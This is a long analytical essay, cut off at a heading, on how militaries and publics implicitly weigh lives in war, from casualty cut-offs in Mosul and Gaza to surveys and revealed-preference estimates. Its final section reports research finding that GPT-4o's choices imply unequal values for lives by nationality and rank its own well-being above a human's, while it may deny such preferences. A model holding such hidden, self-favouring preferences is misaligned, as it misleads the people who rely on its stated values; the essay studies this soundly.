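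A limit on civilian deaths can do little when the estimate is wrong. On 17 March 2017, an American aircraft bombed a building in Mosul to kill two snipers on its second floor. The bomb set off explosives that Islamic State had planted there, and more than 100 civilians died. The officer who approved the strike did not know they were inside, and the investigating general concluded that the officer would have refused if he had known. Even a limit of zero would not have stopped the strike unless somebody had first found out about the civilians.

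Commanders had other complaints. Gersten thought that a fixed number took no account of confusion and split-second timing in battle, and that drone video had encouraged people far from the fighting to join in decisions that belonged to the commander. A number gives those people a standard for checking his decisions, which is awkward for him but useful to an investigator, as at Hatra. David Deptula, a retired lieutenant general, said that the limit of zero was far stricter than the law required and gave Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. Making such a limit public also helps an enemy. A former senior official told BuzzFeed News that militants who had heard the president announce the policy would never travel without a woman in the front seat and a child in the back.

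The defenders wanted a number because the Pentagon understood so little about the harm it caused. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, a former adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Defense Daily that without a cut-off or something like it, commanders don't have to discuss how many civilian deaths are acceptable. Chris Woods, the director of Airwars, a British organisation that tracks civilian deaths, said that he might have worried less about losing the numbers if commanders had got proper feedback on their strikes.

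Garlasco and Woods both distrusted the estimates but disagreed about the limit. Which of them is right depends on the kind of error. If staff always predict half the true number of deaths, a limit of five predicted deaths works like a limit of ten actual deaths, and lowering it still prevents the deadliest strikes. But if staff predict three deaths both for a house with three people in it and for a house with 50, no limit can block the second strike while allowing the first.

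### Do lower limits lead to fewer deaths?

Woods also said there was strong evidence that civilians fare better when the cut-off is lower. The coalition's monthly reports on the war against Islamic State seem to support this. CJTF-OIR's *Combined Joint Task Force* (2016), the report for October 2016, before the wider relaxation, lists 18 new reports of possible civilian casualties. The coalition judged three credible and 12 not credible, and was still assessing the other three. CJTF-OIR's *Combined Joint Task Force* (2017) gives 61 new reports for May 2017, more than three times as many. That month the coalition finished assessing 141 reports and judged 27 of them credible, with 119 deaths.

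The comparison is weaker than it looks. Some of the 119 people had presumably died long before May, perhaps under the stricter limit. The coalition finished 141 assessments, of which at most 99 were for the 38 reports carried over from earlier months and the 61 new ones. At least 42 must have come from a batch of 222 historical cases that Airwars had submitted. The share of finished assessments that the coalition found credible was also almost the same in both months, at 20% and 19%. And the fighting had moved into crowded parts of Mosul, where any limit would probably have led to more deaths than in open country.

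Earlier figures are also unreliable. By April 2016 the military had acknowledged killing or wounding only 26 civilians with more than 40,000 bombs, and a senior defence official told Military Times that the true toll was almost certainly higher. Woods's claim is plausible and fits the data, but the data don't establish it. A fair test would compare deaths per strike on similar targets before and after a change in the limit, using a reliable count of the dead.

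A higher limit can also raise total deaths without making the average strike deadlier, if officers attack more targets because more fall within the limit. Military Times reported that the coalition dropped 3,227 bombs in November 2015, soon after MacFarland gained more authority. That was a record for the war and more than twice the figure for November 2014. But the coalition had also changed its strategy that autumn, so the looser limit may explain only part of the increase.

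### The Israeli orders of October 2023

Israel raised its limits suddenly, and the change came with a far larger rise in deaths. Kingsley (2024) described the orders in the New York Times article *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*, for which reporters interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials and checked the orders with officers who knew them. Israeli protocols had four levels, allowing officers to risk no civilian deaths, up to five, up to ten or up to 20. In earlier wars in Gaza, officers often approved a strike only after concluding that it would hurt no civilians. They could sometimes risk five deaths, but rarely ten or more.

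At 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, hours after Hamas attacked southern Israel, the Israeli military leadership issued an order that set 20 as the standard limit on the civilian deaths mid-ranking officers could risk in each strike. The order also let them attack the lowest-ranking fighters, whereas earlier campaigns had focused on senior commanders, weapons stores and rocket launchers. A senior officer told the reporters that the leadership believed Israel's existence was at stake.

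Senior generals, or sometimes politicians, approved strikes on a few Hamas leaders knowing that each strike would endanger more than 100 civilians. Three of the officers interviewed said one of these targets was Ibrahim Biari, a commander killed in northern Gaza in late October. Airwars estimated that at least 125 other people died in that strike. As in the American system, the limit of 20 determined who could approve a strike but did not cap the number of civilians it could endanger.

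At 10:50 p.m. on 8 October, the day after the order raising the limit per strike, the high command introduced a daily limit, allowing attacks in Gaza to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total. It removed this limit two days later, and officers could then approve as many strikes as they believed were legal.

Officials described the daily total as a precaution to cap the number of strikes. Michael Schmitt, a scholar at West Point, told the Times that mid-ranking officers might instead mistake it for a quota they had to reach. An allowance that expires at midnight makes this more likely, because an officer gains nothing by leaving part of it unused.

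A daily total comes closer to an exchange rate than a limit per strike does. A total of 500 allows 25 strikes that each endanger 20 people, or 100 that each endanger five. If the total can't cover every target, officers have to ask which strikes gain the most for each civilian endangered, and the least valuable strike they still approve reveals a shadow price. A limit per strike never requires officers to weigh one strike against another, and after 10 October nothing else in the orders did either.

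The missing total mattered more because Israel was finding targets much faster than before, partly with automated systems that cross-referenced phone and surveillance data. In the first seven weeks the military fired nearly 30,000 munitions. Airwars documented 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people, almost five times as many as it had documented anywhere in a comparable period since its founding about a decade earlier.

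In 2014, Israel bombed a house that Shaldan al-Najjar, a commander in Palestinian Islamic Jihad, was in. It first telephoned neighbours twice and dropped a small warning projectile on the roof, and nobody died. On 10 October 2023, it attacked without warning while he was visiting his siblings' home. The bomb killed him, 20 relatives and at least one neighbour. The higher limit made such a strike easier to approve, but the military had also made warnings optional and was using very heavy bombs, so the limit was only one cause among several.

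The estimates were poor here too. Israeli officers often assumed that the share of people who had left a building matched the share of phones that had disappeared from the surrounding neighbourhood. On 16 November 2023 the military bombed a house on the edge of Gaza City, aiming at what it said was a Hamas tunnel. Sixteen members of the Malaka family had lived there before the war. If, say, 80% of the neighbourhood's phones had gone, the method would have predicted about three people in the house. Two surviving brothers counted 52 inside, of whom at least 42 died. The military rarely counted the dead in its reviews after strikes, so officers had almost no way to find out how often the method failed.

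The Israeli military acknowledged that its rules had changed after 7 October. It said its forces had consistently used "means and methods that adhere to the rules of law". It also said the war was hardly comparable with others because of the scale of the attack, Hamas's tunnels and its practice of hiding among civilians. Its statement did not address questions about the estimates.

The military had loosened the limits in a single order, and it later used another to begin tightening them. From 5 November 2023, officers needed special permission to endanger more than ten civilians when attacking low-ranking fighters who posed no immediate threat. By late January, they needed it for nearly every strike that endangered that many civilians, except strikes on the most senior Hamas commanders.

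### What replaced the American numbers

Garlasco told Defense Daily in 2021 that the US military had replaced its cut-off values with "civilian harm mitigation", which means training staff, studying where civilians are, investigating deaths and using the results to plan better. The Pentagon turned the idea into a programme in August 2022, with a plan of 11 objectives and 133 actions. It put specialists in the regional commands and set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence for training and research. It also paid for a database of civilian harm, which could have provided the feedback that Woods and Garlasco said was missing.

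The DoD Inspector General (2026) found that by February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven of the objectives and partly completed the other four. That month the acting head of policy and the Secretary of the Army proposed to shrink or abolish the programme. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, asked senior commanders whether to cut 65% of the staff, keep only a small office in Washington or end the programme. Nine chose the mildest cut and two rejected every option, according to ProPublica's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026). Hegseth cut much further than any of them had asked, and the staff fell from just under 200 to about two dozen. Central Command, which had said it needed at least nine of its 16 specialists, had one left when the war with Iran began.

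The cuts went ahead without a formal decision. The Inspector General noted that Hegseth had still not announced one by April 2026, although the programme's steering committee had stopped meeting and the Army had stopped paying for the database. Federal law still requires a policy on civilian casualties and a working centre. *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reported that the department had also developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work.

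On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, an American strike hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian health officials put the death toll at more than 165, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026). Senators asked whether the cuts had contributed. They may have, because early reports blamed outdated intelligence, and the specialists' work included watching who went in and out of a building to tell a headquarters from a school. If planners thought the school was a military site, no casualty limit would have helped, because they would have expected few or no civilian deaths.

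In the dispute over the programme, Hegseth objected to "overbearing rules of engagement", and money hardly came into it. ProPublica reported that the programme cost about $80m a year across all the commands. At the $14.2m that American transport officials use for a statistical life, preventing six deaths a year would justify that cost, and the Pentagon acknowledged killing 153 civilians in 2025. A government that put a lower value on foreign lives would need the programme to prevent more deaths. Central Command answered the objection by saying that the programme made its forces more precise and therefore "more lethal". That may well be true, but this argument also let the commanders defend the programme without saying how much military advantage they would give up to protect civilians.

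By late 2026 the Pentagon was considering a partial revival of its civilian protection programme. In April Elbridge Colby, the head of policy, had proposed employing 70 staff and moving the centre from the Army to the Joint Staff. Hegseth had not yet signed the proposal at the end of August, according to *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (Fadel and Bowman, 2026). *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026) reported that the United States sent no delegation to a September meeting on protecting civilians at NATO headquarters, although it had co-founded the group that met.

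### Restraint or licence?

A cut-off can restrain some officers and lead others to accept more deaths. If the number is ten, an officer who would have accepted 15 deaths must now ask for approval, but one who would have refused anything above three now has official permission for ten. BuzzFeed News reported a remark that suggests the second effect. An intelligence official had asked a drone operator how his team decided when there were too many civilians to attack. "As long as it's under 10," the operator answered, "we're good to take the shot." The story comes from one unnamed source, but in it the operator treats a limit on his authority as settling whether an attack is morally acceptable.

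The number's effect depends on how it compares with what officers would have done without it. The zero against Islamic State was below what the law allowed and probably below what many commanders would have chosen, so it mostly restrained them. Israel's 20 was four times the most that its officers could usually risk in earlier wars, so it mostly allowed them to risk more. A cut-off also restrains officers only if their superiors sometimes refuse requests to exceed it. If they always approve, as Gersten remembered, the cut-off does little more than add a delay.

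Armed forces can remove the number and still permit the strikes. Allam reported in March 2026 that the Trump administration had lowered the level of authority needed to use lethal force. This has much the same effect as raising a cut-off, because fewer strikes go to a senior officer, but it gives outsiders no figure to compare with the old one. The investigators at Hatra had such a figure. Without it, they would have had to argue that the expected harm was excessive, and experts disagree widely about what "excessive" means.

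## Can the missing weights be inferred from past decisions or from surveys?

A planner with no stated exchange rate could try to infer one from what governments have paid to save lives, or survey many people and average their answers. Researchers have done both, and their estimates from American military decisions run from almost nothing to millions of dollars per death. In one survey, a quarter of the respondents would accept at most 26 civilian deaths to save one soldier, while half would accept a thousand. These ranges are too wide to determine which plan to use for the port.

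### What a choice reveals

In the port example, picking plan B over A and C implied a rate between $4m and $20m a death. The general rule is that if a leader chooses plan *i* when plan *j* was available, then

*mᵢ* + *w* × *dᵢ* ≤ *mⱼ* + *w* × *dⱼ*,

where *m* is a plan's cost in money, *d* its expected deaths and *w* the weight on a death. Choosing the safer and dearer plan puts a floor under *w*, and choosing the cheaper and deadlier plan puts a ceiling on it. In both cases the limit is the difference in money divided by the difference in deaths.

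Further choices can narrow the range. Suppose the leader later spends $300m on a convoy escort that saves 30 people, but refuses to spend $240m on a field hospital that would save 20. The first decision raises the floor to $10m per life, and the second lowers the ceiling to $12m.

All this assumes that the leader knew about the other plans, believed the same figures as the planner, and cared only about money and deaths. If the staff never mentioned plan C, choosing B puts no ceiling on *w*. If the leader thought plan C's extra $5bn would save only 50 people, not 250, the ceiling is $100m instead of $20m. And if the leader rejected plan C because it was too slow to finish before winter, the choice provides very little evidence of how they weigh lives against money.

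Real choices also contradict each other. A government may pay $10m to save a life in March and refuse to pay $5m in April, and no value of *w* fits both decisions. Analysts usually deal with this by assuming that people sometimes choose the worse option, but less often than the better one, and then finding the weight that makes the observed choices most likely. This method produces a figure from almost any set of choices, including those of someone who never had such a weight.

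### What the Air Force paid to save a pilot

Schelling's student Jack Carlson applied this reasoning to the Air Force in his 1963 dissertation. Banzhaf describes two calculations. One used the emergency rules that told pilots who lost the artificial "feel" in their flight controls when to eject and when to try to land. Ejecting more often saves pilots but loses aircraft, and from that trade-off Carlson calculated that the Air Force valued a pilot's life at no less than $270,000.

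Carlson thought the cost of training a pilot easily justified that sum. The rule therefore doesn't show that the Air Force put any value on a pilot's life beyond the training.

The other calculation used the escape capsule for the B-58 bomber. The Air Force first estimated that the capsule would cost $80m to design. Carlson added typical cost overruns, maintenance and depreciation, assumed that the capsule would save one to three lives a year, and concluded that the Air Force valued a pilot's life at no less than $1.17m to $9.0m, depending on the assumptions.

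The capsule figure is at least four times the ejection figure, but they are consistent because both are lower bounds. An Air Force willing to pay $9m to save a pilot would also pay $270,000. To find an upper bound, Carlson would have needed a safety measure that the Air Force had rejected as too expensive, and a proposal rejected in committee may leave no record. The overruns belong in the calculation only if the generals expected them, because otherwise nobody had agreed to pay that money to save lives.

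Carlson knew that the generals had other motives. Some, such as Curtis LeMay, were former pilots and identified with the men in the cockpit. The capsule was also a sign to crews that the Air Force valued them, which may have improved morale. Carlson sometimes suggested that the Air Force might value pilots too highly, in which case higher levels of government should review its decisions. A planner that copied the Air Force's rate would assume that the Air Force valued pilots correctly.

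The dissertation also mentioned hazard pay. A pilot accepted an extra yearly risk of death of 2.3 to 4.6 in 1,000 for about $2,280. Dividing the money by the risk gives $491,000 to $983,000 a life. Banzhaf explains that Carlson did not do this calculation because he was asking what a life was worth to the state, and the pay showed only what a pilot would accept for a risk.

### Tanks, trucks and infantrymen

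A later study, *Reducing Risks in Wartime Through Capital-Labor Substitution* (Rohlfs, Sullivan and Kniesner, 2015), used far better data, from American divisions on the Western Front in the Second World War. Tanks cost more than riflemen, but a division with many riflemen exposes more people to enemy fire. In 2009 dollars, deploying a division for nearly 11 months cost about $2.2bn for infantry and $5.1bn for armour. A reorganisation that began in 1943 cut the cost of an armoured division to $2.9bn. Using records of all 144,534 deaths in American ground divisions, the researchers estimated what it would have cost to save one more life by adding tanks while achieving the same military results.

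In an infantry division, the Army could have saved more men at $0.5m each and didn't, so it acted as if an infantryman's life was worth $0.5m or less. In an armoured division, where the Army had already bought many tanks, the preferred estimates of the value it placed on a life were between $2m and $6m. Young men at the time valued their own lives at roughly $1m to $2m, judging by what they accepted for taking small risks.

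Taken literally, these figures mean that the Army valued a soldier in an armoured division at least four times as highly as an infantryman. Probably no one in Washington held that view. Tanks needed a lot of petrol and struggled on wet or rugged ground, so the Army had reasons not to use them everywhere. Before the war, conservative senior officers and congressional budget cuts had also slowed their adoption.

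The inference holds only if the government acted as though it had balanced the cost of the last life saved against its value. Results from Rohlfs and colleagues make this doubtful. Reorganising the armoured divisions cut their cost with little increase in deaths, and reorganising the airborne divisions cut deaths with little increase in cost. If the Army could make improvements like these, its earlier divisions were not on the efficient frontier. Choosing them was like choosing plan D over plan B for the port, a mistake that no weight can justify and from which no weight can be inferred.

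Mistaken beliefs matter even more in a study of armoured vehicles. During the war on terror, the US Army replaced light vehicles costing about $50,000 each with better protected ones at $170,000, then replaced many of those with heavily protected ones at $600,000. Rohlfs and Sullivan (2011), in *The Cost-Effectiveness of Armored Tactical Wheeled Vehicles for Overseas U.S. Army Operations*, followed a sample of about a fifth of the Army's battalions in one theatre over 71 months. They compared deaths before and after each unit received new vehicles, allowing for where and when it was fighting.

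Replacing 100 light vehicles with the medium type cost about $561,000 a month, including transport, fuel and maintenance. If a life is valued at $7.5m, the swap had to prevent one death every 13 months to be worth the money. For infantry units, the estimated cost of each life saved ranged from $1.1m to $24.6m. Four of the seven estimates, all $13.4m or more, were not adjusted for lasting differences between units. The three adjusted estimates were $9.1m, $1.8m and $1.1m. Rohlfs and Sullivan prefer the lower figures, partly because the share of vehicles missing from the data varied between units. For administrative and support units, the medium vehicles did not reduce deaths.

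The heaviest vehicles saved few additional lives, or none. For infantry, four of the seven estimates ranged from $15.8m to $424m per life saved, and the other three showed a slight rise in deaths. The choice of comparison matters a good deal for the medium vehicles, although Rohlfs and Sullivan later told a critic that their results were stable. It matters much less for the heaviest vehicles, which failed the cost test in every comparison.

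The Pentagon spent $35bn in three years on MRAPs, the heaviest vehicles. An analyst who inferred the value of a soldier's life from that spending could greatly overestimate the value the Army used, because officials seem to have believed that the vehicles saved far more people than they did. The article *The MRAP* quotes Rohlfs and Sullivan's complaint that the Defense Department had counted every soldier inside an attacked MRAP as a life saved. That would be correct only if everyone inside would have died in the older armoured vehicle. An official who believed the count could have approved the purchase while putting an ordinary value on a life.

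The officials may also have been less wrong than they appear from the figures. The heaviest vehicles arrived during a calm period, when there were few deaths left to prevent. Rohlfs and Sullivan's rough calculation for a more violent period gives $1.4m to $4.1m per life saved, which would have made the vehicles a bargain. The study also left out any help the vehicles gave to missions. John Urias, the president of the manufacturer Oshkosh Defense, answered the criticism by asking how anyone could value an American life, which he called "priceless". A planner can't tell from the $35bn whether the buyers agreed with him, miscounted or expected a worse war.

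### What soldiers accept for themselves

Re-enlistment gives cleaner evidence, because many soldiers face the same choice but are offered different amounts of money. *The Heterogeneous Value of a Statistical Life* (Greenberg, Greenstone and colleagues, 2021) studies 430,000 American soldiers who decided whether to stay after finishing their first term between 2002 and 2010. The Army often changed its re-enlistment bonuses and set them by occupation, and the risks changed too. For an infantryman, the chance of dying over four years rose from 3.5 in 1,000 in 2002 to 24.6 in 1,000 in 2007.

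An extra $1,000 of bonus for a four-year term raised the share who re-enlisted by 0.46 percentage points. An extra 1 in 1,000 risk of death lowered it by about 0.26 points. A bonus of about $565 would cancel out the extra risk, and $565 divided by 1/1,000 is $565,000 for one expected death. The average was between $500,000 and $900,000 across versions of the calculation. That is less than a tenth of the $11.8m that Kniesner and colleagues want the Pentagon to use.

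The value varied widely around the average, depending on job and risk. At a four-year risk of 8 in 1,000, it was $370,000 for men in combat jobs and $2.8m for men in other jobs, probably because people who mind danger less choose combat. For men in combat jobs, the value rose from $180,000 at a risk of 1 in 1,000 to $2m at 24 in 1,000.

In the port example, if 20,000 soldiers land and all the expected deaths are among them, each soldier faces a risk of death of 7.5 in 1,000 under plan C, 20 in 1,000 under plan B and 45 in 1,000 under plan A. A soldier would demand more money for each extra unit of risk under plan A than under plan C. No single value of *w* describes that attitude, because the weight depends on the plan.

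These rates also reflect the soldiers' choices rather than the state's, and a soldier who accepted a bonus for four more years did not agree to take part in a particular landing. A planner that used the figures directly would spend less to protect an infantryman than a clerk facing the same risk, because men in combat jobs ask for less money to face danger.

| Choice | Who chose | What it implies about one death |
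|---|---|---|
| Ejection rules, by 1963 | US Air Force | Worth at least $270,000 |
| Escape capsule for the B-58, by 1963 | US Air Force | Worth at least $1.17m to $9.0m |
| Few tanks in infantry divisions, 1940s | US Army | Worth $0 to $0.5m |
| Many tanks in armoured divisions, 1940s | US Army | Worth $2m to $6m |
| Medium armour for infantry vehicles | US Army | Cost $1.1m to $24.6m to prevent |
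| Re-enlistment, 2002–10 | Soldiers | Worth $0.5m to $0.9m to the soldier |

The figures are in dollars of different years. Consumer prices have risen roughly tenfold since 1963, so the capsule implies about $12m to $90m today. A planner using that range would reject plan A for the port and, at the upper end, plan B as well. A planner using either the 1940s infantry figure or the re-enlistment figure would choose plan A, with 900 expected deaths. A planner could therefore justify any plan on the frontier by choosing which decisions to learn from.

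### Asking the experts

None of these choices involved enemy civilians, whose deaths raise the hardest questions about proportionality. For *Unreliable protection*, Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues (2020) surveyed 289 academic experts on the law and ethics of war from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 American citizens, according to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*. Each participant read two wartime scenarios and said how much harm to civilians would be legitimate.

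The researchers checked whether people agreed with each other, responded to facts that should matter, and resisted influences that shouldn't. Unlike laypeople, experts and officers responded well to the relevant facts and understood the principle in the abstract. But neither the experts nor the officers came reasonably close to agreeing on how many deaths were acceptable.

An invented case shows how both findings can be true. Three officers would accept 2, 10 and 40 civilian deaths to destroy a fuel depot, and 4, 20 and 80 to destroy a headquarters. All of them think the headquarters justifies twice as many deaths, so each responds sensibly to the value of the target. A planner could learn that ratio from them, but not how many deaths the depot justifies, because the average of 17 is far from every officer's answer.

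Sulitzeanu-Kenan described the missing number as a coefficient that converts military value into permitted civilian deaths. The team had hoped experts would help find it, "but they couldn't". Amichai Cohen, a legal scholar at the institute, concluded that the law should focus on the steps an army takes before an attack and on how it investigates the harm afterwards. Those steps are useful, but an officer can follow them and still not know whether 12 deaths are too many.

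De Wijze, Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2022) argue in *In Bello Proportionality* that the disagreement among experts casts serious doubt on their ability to give practical guidance. They suggest approaching proportionality through virtue ethics, which judges an action by the character it expresses, such as courage, restraint or cruelty. This approach suits human commanders, whom an army can train and promote for good judgement. It is less useful to a planner that needs a weight, because somebody must still choose which commanders it should imitate, and decent commanders may disagree as much as the experts did.

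The survey did find that Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian deaths than American officers. In October 2023, an order from above raised the standard limit to 20 civilian deaths a strike. The Israeli officers' own views may not have changed by then, but a planner that had learned from their survey answers would have poorly predicted what their superiors soon allowed.

### Why the experts disagree

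An earlier experiment, *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* (2016), helps explain the disagreement. In mid-2013, 331 Israeli legal experts, half of them postgraduate law students, each read one of 16 versions of a plan to kill suspected terrorists in Gaza and judged whether the plan was proportionate. The versions combined four goals, from punishing past attacks to preventing a severe one by killing senior figures, with four levels of danger to other people's rights.

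| Change in the plan | Change in the chance of a "proportionate" verdict | Statistically reliable? |
|---|---|---|
| Prevents attacks instead of punishing them | +20.0 points | Yes |
| The attack it prevents would be severe | −1.2 points | No |
| The targets are senior | +7.6 points | No |
| Capture is not feasible | +13.6 points | Borderline |
| The car is outside the city | +23.7 points | Yes |
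| The targets are on a motorcycle, not in a car | +1.9 points | No |

The experts' judgments depended on whether the plan would prevent attacks and whether bystanders were nearby, but hardly on how severe the prevented attack would be. This makes it hard to infer an exchange rate, because a rate requires people to care about amounts. The wording of the version that tested severity may have been too weak, and each version had only about 20 readers. But if the result is right, the experts were sorting plans into acceptable and unacceptable kinds, much as people with protected values do.

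Experts on the hawkish side of Israeli politics were also more likely than doves to find the same plan proportionate. The researchers found no sign that hawks and doves processed the facts differently, so the two groups apparently responded to the same considerations from different starting points. This resembles the case of the three officers and their depot. A panel's average verdict therefore depends on how many hawks are on it, so whoever chooses the members partly determines the weight inferred from their answers.

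### Asking the public

A democratic leader might reasonably care more about what voters think than what law professors think. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino (2017) asked Americans to imagine a war with Iran in which the president could either continue a ground invasion, which might kill 20,000 American soldiers, or bomb an Iranian city. In different versions, the bombing would kill 100,000 or two million Iranian civilians, which is 5 or 100 for each soldier spared.

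About 60% of respondents approved of a nuclear strike that killed 100,000 people, and almost as many approved of one that killed two million. Sagan told The Harvard Crimson (2017) that the difference was statistically insignificant. He told Stanford News (2017) that public support for protecting civilians was "shallow and easily overcome by the pressures of war".

If the approval answers measured an exchange rate, they would imply that most Americans would kill at least 100 Iranian civilians to save one American soldier. But respondents were also asked which option they preferred. War on the Rocks reports that they preferred killing 100,000 civilians to the invasion, whether the bombs were nuclear or conventional, but preferred the invasion to killing two million. By that measure, the public's rate was between 5 and 100 civilians for each soldier. Many respondents would evidently support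 a president who did something they would not have chosen themselves, so approval measures loyalty as well as values. Some may also have wanted revenge on Iran, a motive unrelated to saving soldiers.

The result also depends on what people think about first. *The Stopping Power of Norms* (Carpenter and Montgomery, 2020) repeated a key question from the survey with variations. More than 80% of Americans agreed at least somewhat that civilians should never be the object of attack, according to UMass Amherst. People asked to think about law and ethics before the question about the city were much less likely to approve of the strike, regardless of what they knew about the law or thought of that principle.

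The two teams continued the argument in *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*. It is unclear which version of the question is closer to real life. A president's lawyers would raise the law before a strike, as the later survey did, but voters watching American soldiers die might think about little besides those deaths. Another survey, about North Korea, with possible deaths ranging from 15,000 to 1.5 million, led to a similar dispute. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Americans are shockingly willing to kill civilians* (2019) criticized the press for focusing on the disturbing half of a finding that the researchers had called both reassuring and disturbing.

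*Not Just a War Theory* found that Americans accept fewer civilian deaths when a target matters less, and that most would risk some American soldiers to spare a larger number of foreign civilians. But they heavily favoured their own soldiers. In *Weighing Lives in War*, an experiment about a fictional operation in Afghanistan, Americans accepted the accidental deaths of foreign civilians much more readily than those of American civilians.

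*The enemy as animal* (Bruneau and Kteily, 2017) reports the most direct survey question about lives, which 521 Israelis answered in August 2014, during the fighting in Gaza. The question described a wounded soldier whose comrades could save him only by firing a mortar into a crowded neighbourhood. Respondents gave the largest number of Palestinian civilian casualties they would accept to save him, from 0 to 1,000.

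The average was 575, but few people gave an answer near it. A quarter said 26 or fewer, and half chose the maximum of 1,000. The survey shows only that this half had a limit of at least 1,000. Some may have had a higher number in mind, while others may have meant that no number of enemy civilians could outweigh one of their own soldiers. If the form had gone up to 10,000 and they had again chosen the maximum, the average would have been about 5,000. The average therefore depended as much on the maximum the researchers set as on what the respondents believed.

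### Noise, disagreement or no rate to find

The spread in these answers could have three explanations, and each calls for a different response from a planner. People may roughly agree but answer carelessly, so averaging many answers would bring the planner close to the right number. They may have firm but different rates, so the average would be nobody's rate and the planner would have to know whose rate should count. Or they may have no rate until somebody asks, so the question would help create the answer.

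Careless answers can't explain most of the spread, because the differences follow a pattern. Hawks differ from doves, and American officers differ from Israeli ones. In the Gaza survey, Israelis who were more conservative, or who rated Palestinians as less fully human, accepted more deaths. Surveying more people would make the average more precise, but it would still depend just as much on who answered.

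There is also good evidence that many people have no settled rate. A person with a firm rate should give much the same answer each time, but a few questions about law and ethics changed the number of Americans willing to bomb a city. In Bartels and Medin's experiment, a different answer format reversed the link between protected values and insensitivity to numbers. A test is still needed that asks the same officers again after a few months, with the scenarios in a different order. If each officer repeated their earlier answers but the officers still differed from each other, their disagreements would be real. If their own answers changed, there would be few settled rates for a planner to discover.

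I would interpret such a test differently for laypeople and for officers who approve strikes every week, because the officers may have settled on a rate through practice, which an imaginary scenario cannot replace. For the public, existing evidence suggests that answers depend on both political and national loyalties, which push them up or down, and the wording of the question, which shifts them further.

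### What a planner would copy from past wars

Records of real strikes avoid some of these problems, because the officers faced real consequences. But the records reflect the officers' errors as well as their values. At the Malaka family's house in Gaza, an estimate based on counting phones might have predicted about three deaths, but at least 42 people died. A planner trained on the death toll would infer that the officers accepted 42 deaths for a tunnel. A planner trained on the predictions would come closer to the number of deaths they meant to accept, but if it also learned to predict deaths from the same records, it would repeat the underestimate.

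Missing records also distort what a planner can infer from past decisions. Files on completed strikes leave out many of the strikes that officers considered and dropped, and those decisions would show an upper limit on the deaths they accepted. In the port example, a planner that saw the plans a government carried out but not those it rejected as too bloody could not tell whether the government was careful or reckless.

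Other distortions are moral. *What I don't know can hurt you* found that people judge a bystander's death more acceptable when they don't know who the bystander is. Pilots and targeting staff seldom know, so they probably gave civilians less weight in past decisions than they would have if they had known who the victims were. A planner trained on those decisions would treat ignorance about the victims as a judgement about their worth. It would also learn that foreigners matter less than compatriots and, if it took the divisions of the 1940s at face value, that tank crews matter more than riflemen. Some leaders would defend the preference for compatriots, but hardly any would defend the other two distortions.

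To correct for such errors, engineers would have to know which parts of a decision were mistakes. The same choice can come from a leader who cares little about lives and judges the facts well, or from one who cares a great deal and misjudges them. Observing more choices of the same kind doesn't show which explanation is right. Evidence of what the leader believed at the time, such as the estimates in the briefing papers, can help. So can algorithms that keep a range of possible weights instead of settling on one.

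The problem grows once the planner's own advice enters the record. Suppose the planner guesses that a death counts for $5m, recommends plan B on that basis, and the minister signs. The record now contains a choice consistent with $5m per death, although the minister may have signed because the staff recommended the plan. If the next version of the planner learns from that record, it will become more confident in the $5m figure, even though no minister chose it.

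## What weights do AI models supply when nobody states them?

A large language model, an AI system that learns to write from huge amounts of text, will usually choose between two plans even if nobody has told it what a death is worth. Its choices imply exchange rates, just as a minister's do, but the model's are much easier to study because researchers can ask it thousands of questions. Those who did so found rates that few leaders would defend. Later work found that the rates change with the task the model is doing.

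### How to measure a model's exchange rates

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, measured the rates in four steps.

1. They described two outcomes and asked the model which it preferred, accepting only "A" or "B" as an answer. They also swapped the options, so that a model that always answered "A" would count as indifferent.
2. They gave each outcome a utility, a number that is higher the more often the model chose that outcome over others.
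3. They used outcomes that were quantities of something, such as lives in a particular country, and fitted a curve showing how utility rose with the quantity.
4. They worked out how much of one thing had the same utility as a given amount of another.

The second step has to allow for inconsistency, since a model may answer the same question differently the next time. The researchers therefore treated each utility as a bell curve with a mean μ and a variance σ². The chance that the model chooses *x* over *y* is then

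Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns a gap between the means into a probability. With no gap, the model picks each outcome half the time. With a gap of 0.67 times the square root, it picks *x* about 75% of the time.

The curve in the third step is logarithmic. The utility of *N* units of something is

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*,

where *a* shows how strongly the model responds to numbers and *b* how much it favours that thing whatever the number. On such a curve, saving 750 people instead of 500 adds no more utility than saving 15 instead of 10. The port example works differently, because there every death costs the same *w*.

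If two countries have the same *a*, the number of lives in country Y that match one life in country X is

exp((*b*ₓ − *b*ᵧ) ÷ *a*).

With *a* = 1 and a gap of 2.3 between the *b*s, one life in X counts for ten in Y.

Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, valued lives in the United States below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan. It would give up roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. When asked directly, the model may deny preferring one country's people to another's, much like a leader who says that life has no price but makes decisions that imply one.

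A ratio of ten to one between nationalities can come from a strong preference or from a weak response to the number of lives, and the ratio alone doesn't show which. In the invented case above, doubling *a* to 2 cuts the ratio from ten to about three, even though the gap between the *b*s stays the same. If a model's choices barely change when 100 people would live instead of 10, a mild bias will produce extreme ratios.

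The choices were not random, though. In a wider test with 500 outcomes and 23 models, the largest models almost never preferred *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. The preferences also carried over to questions with no fixed options, such as which painting to save from a burning museum. On these questions, the largest models named the outcome with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. More capable models also had more similar preferences, so a second company's model would be a weak check on the first.

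### The same lives in a news article and a vlog

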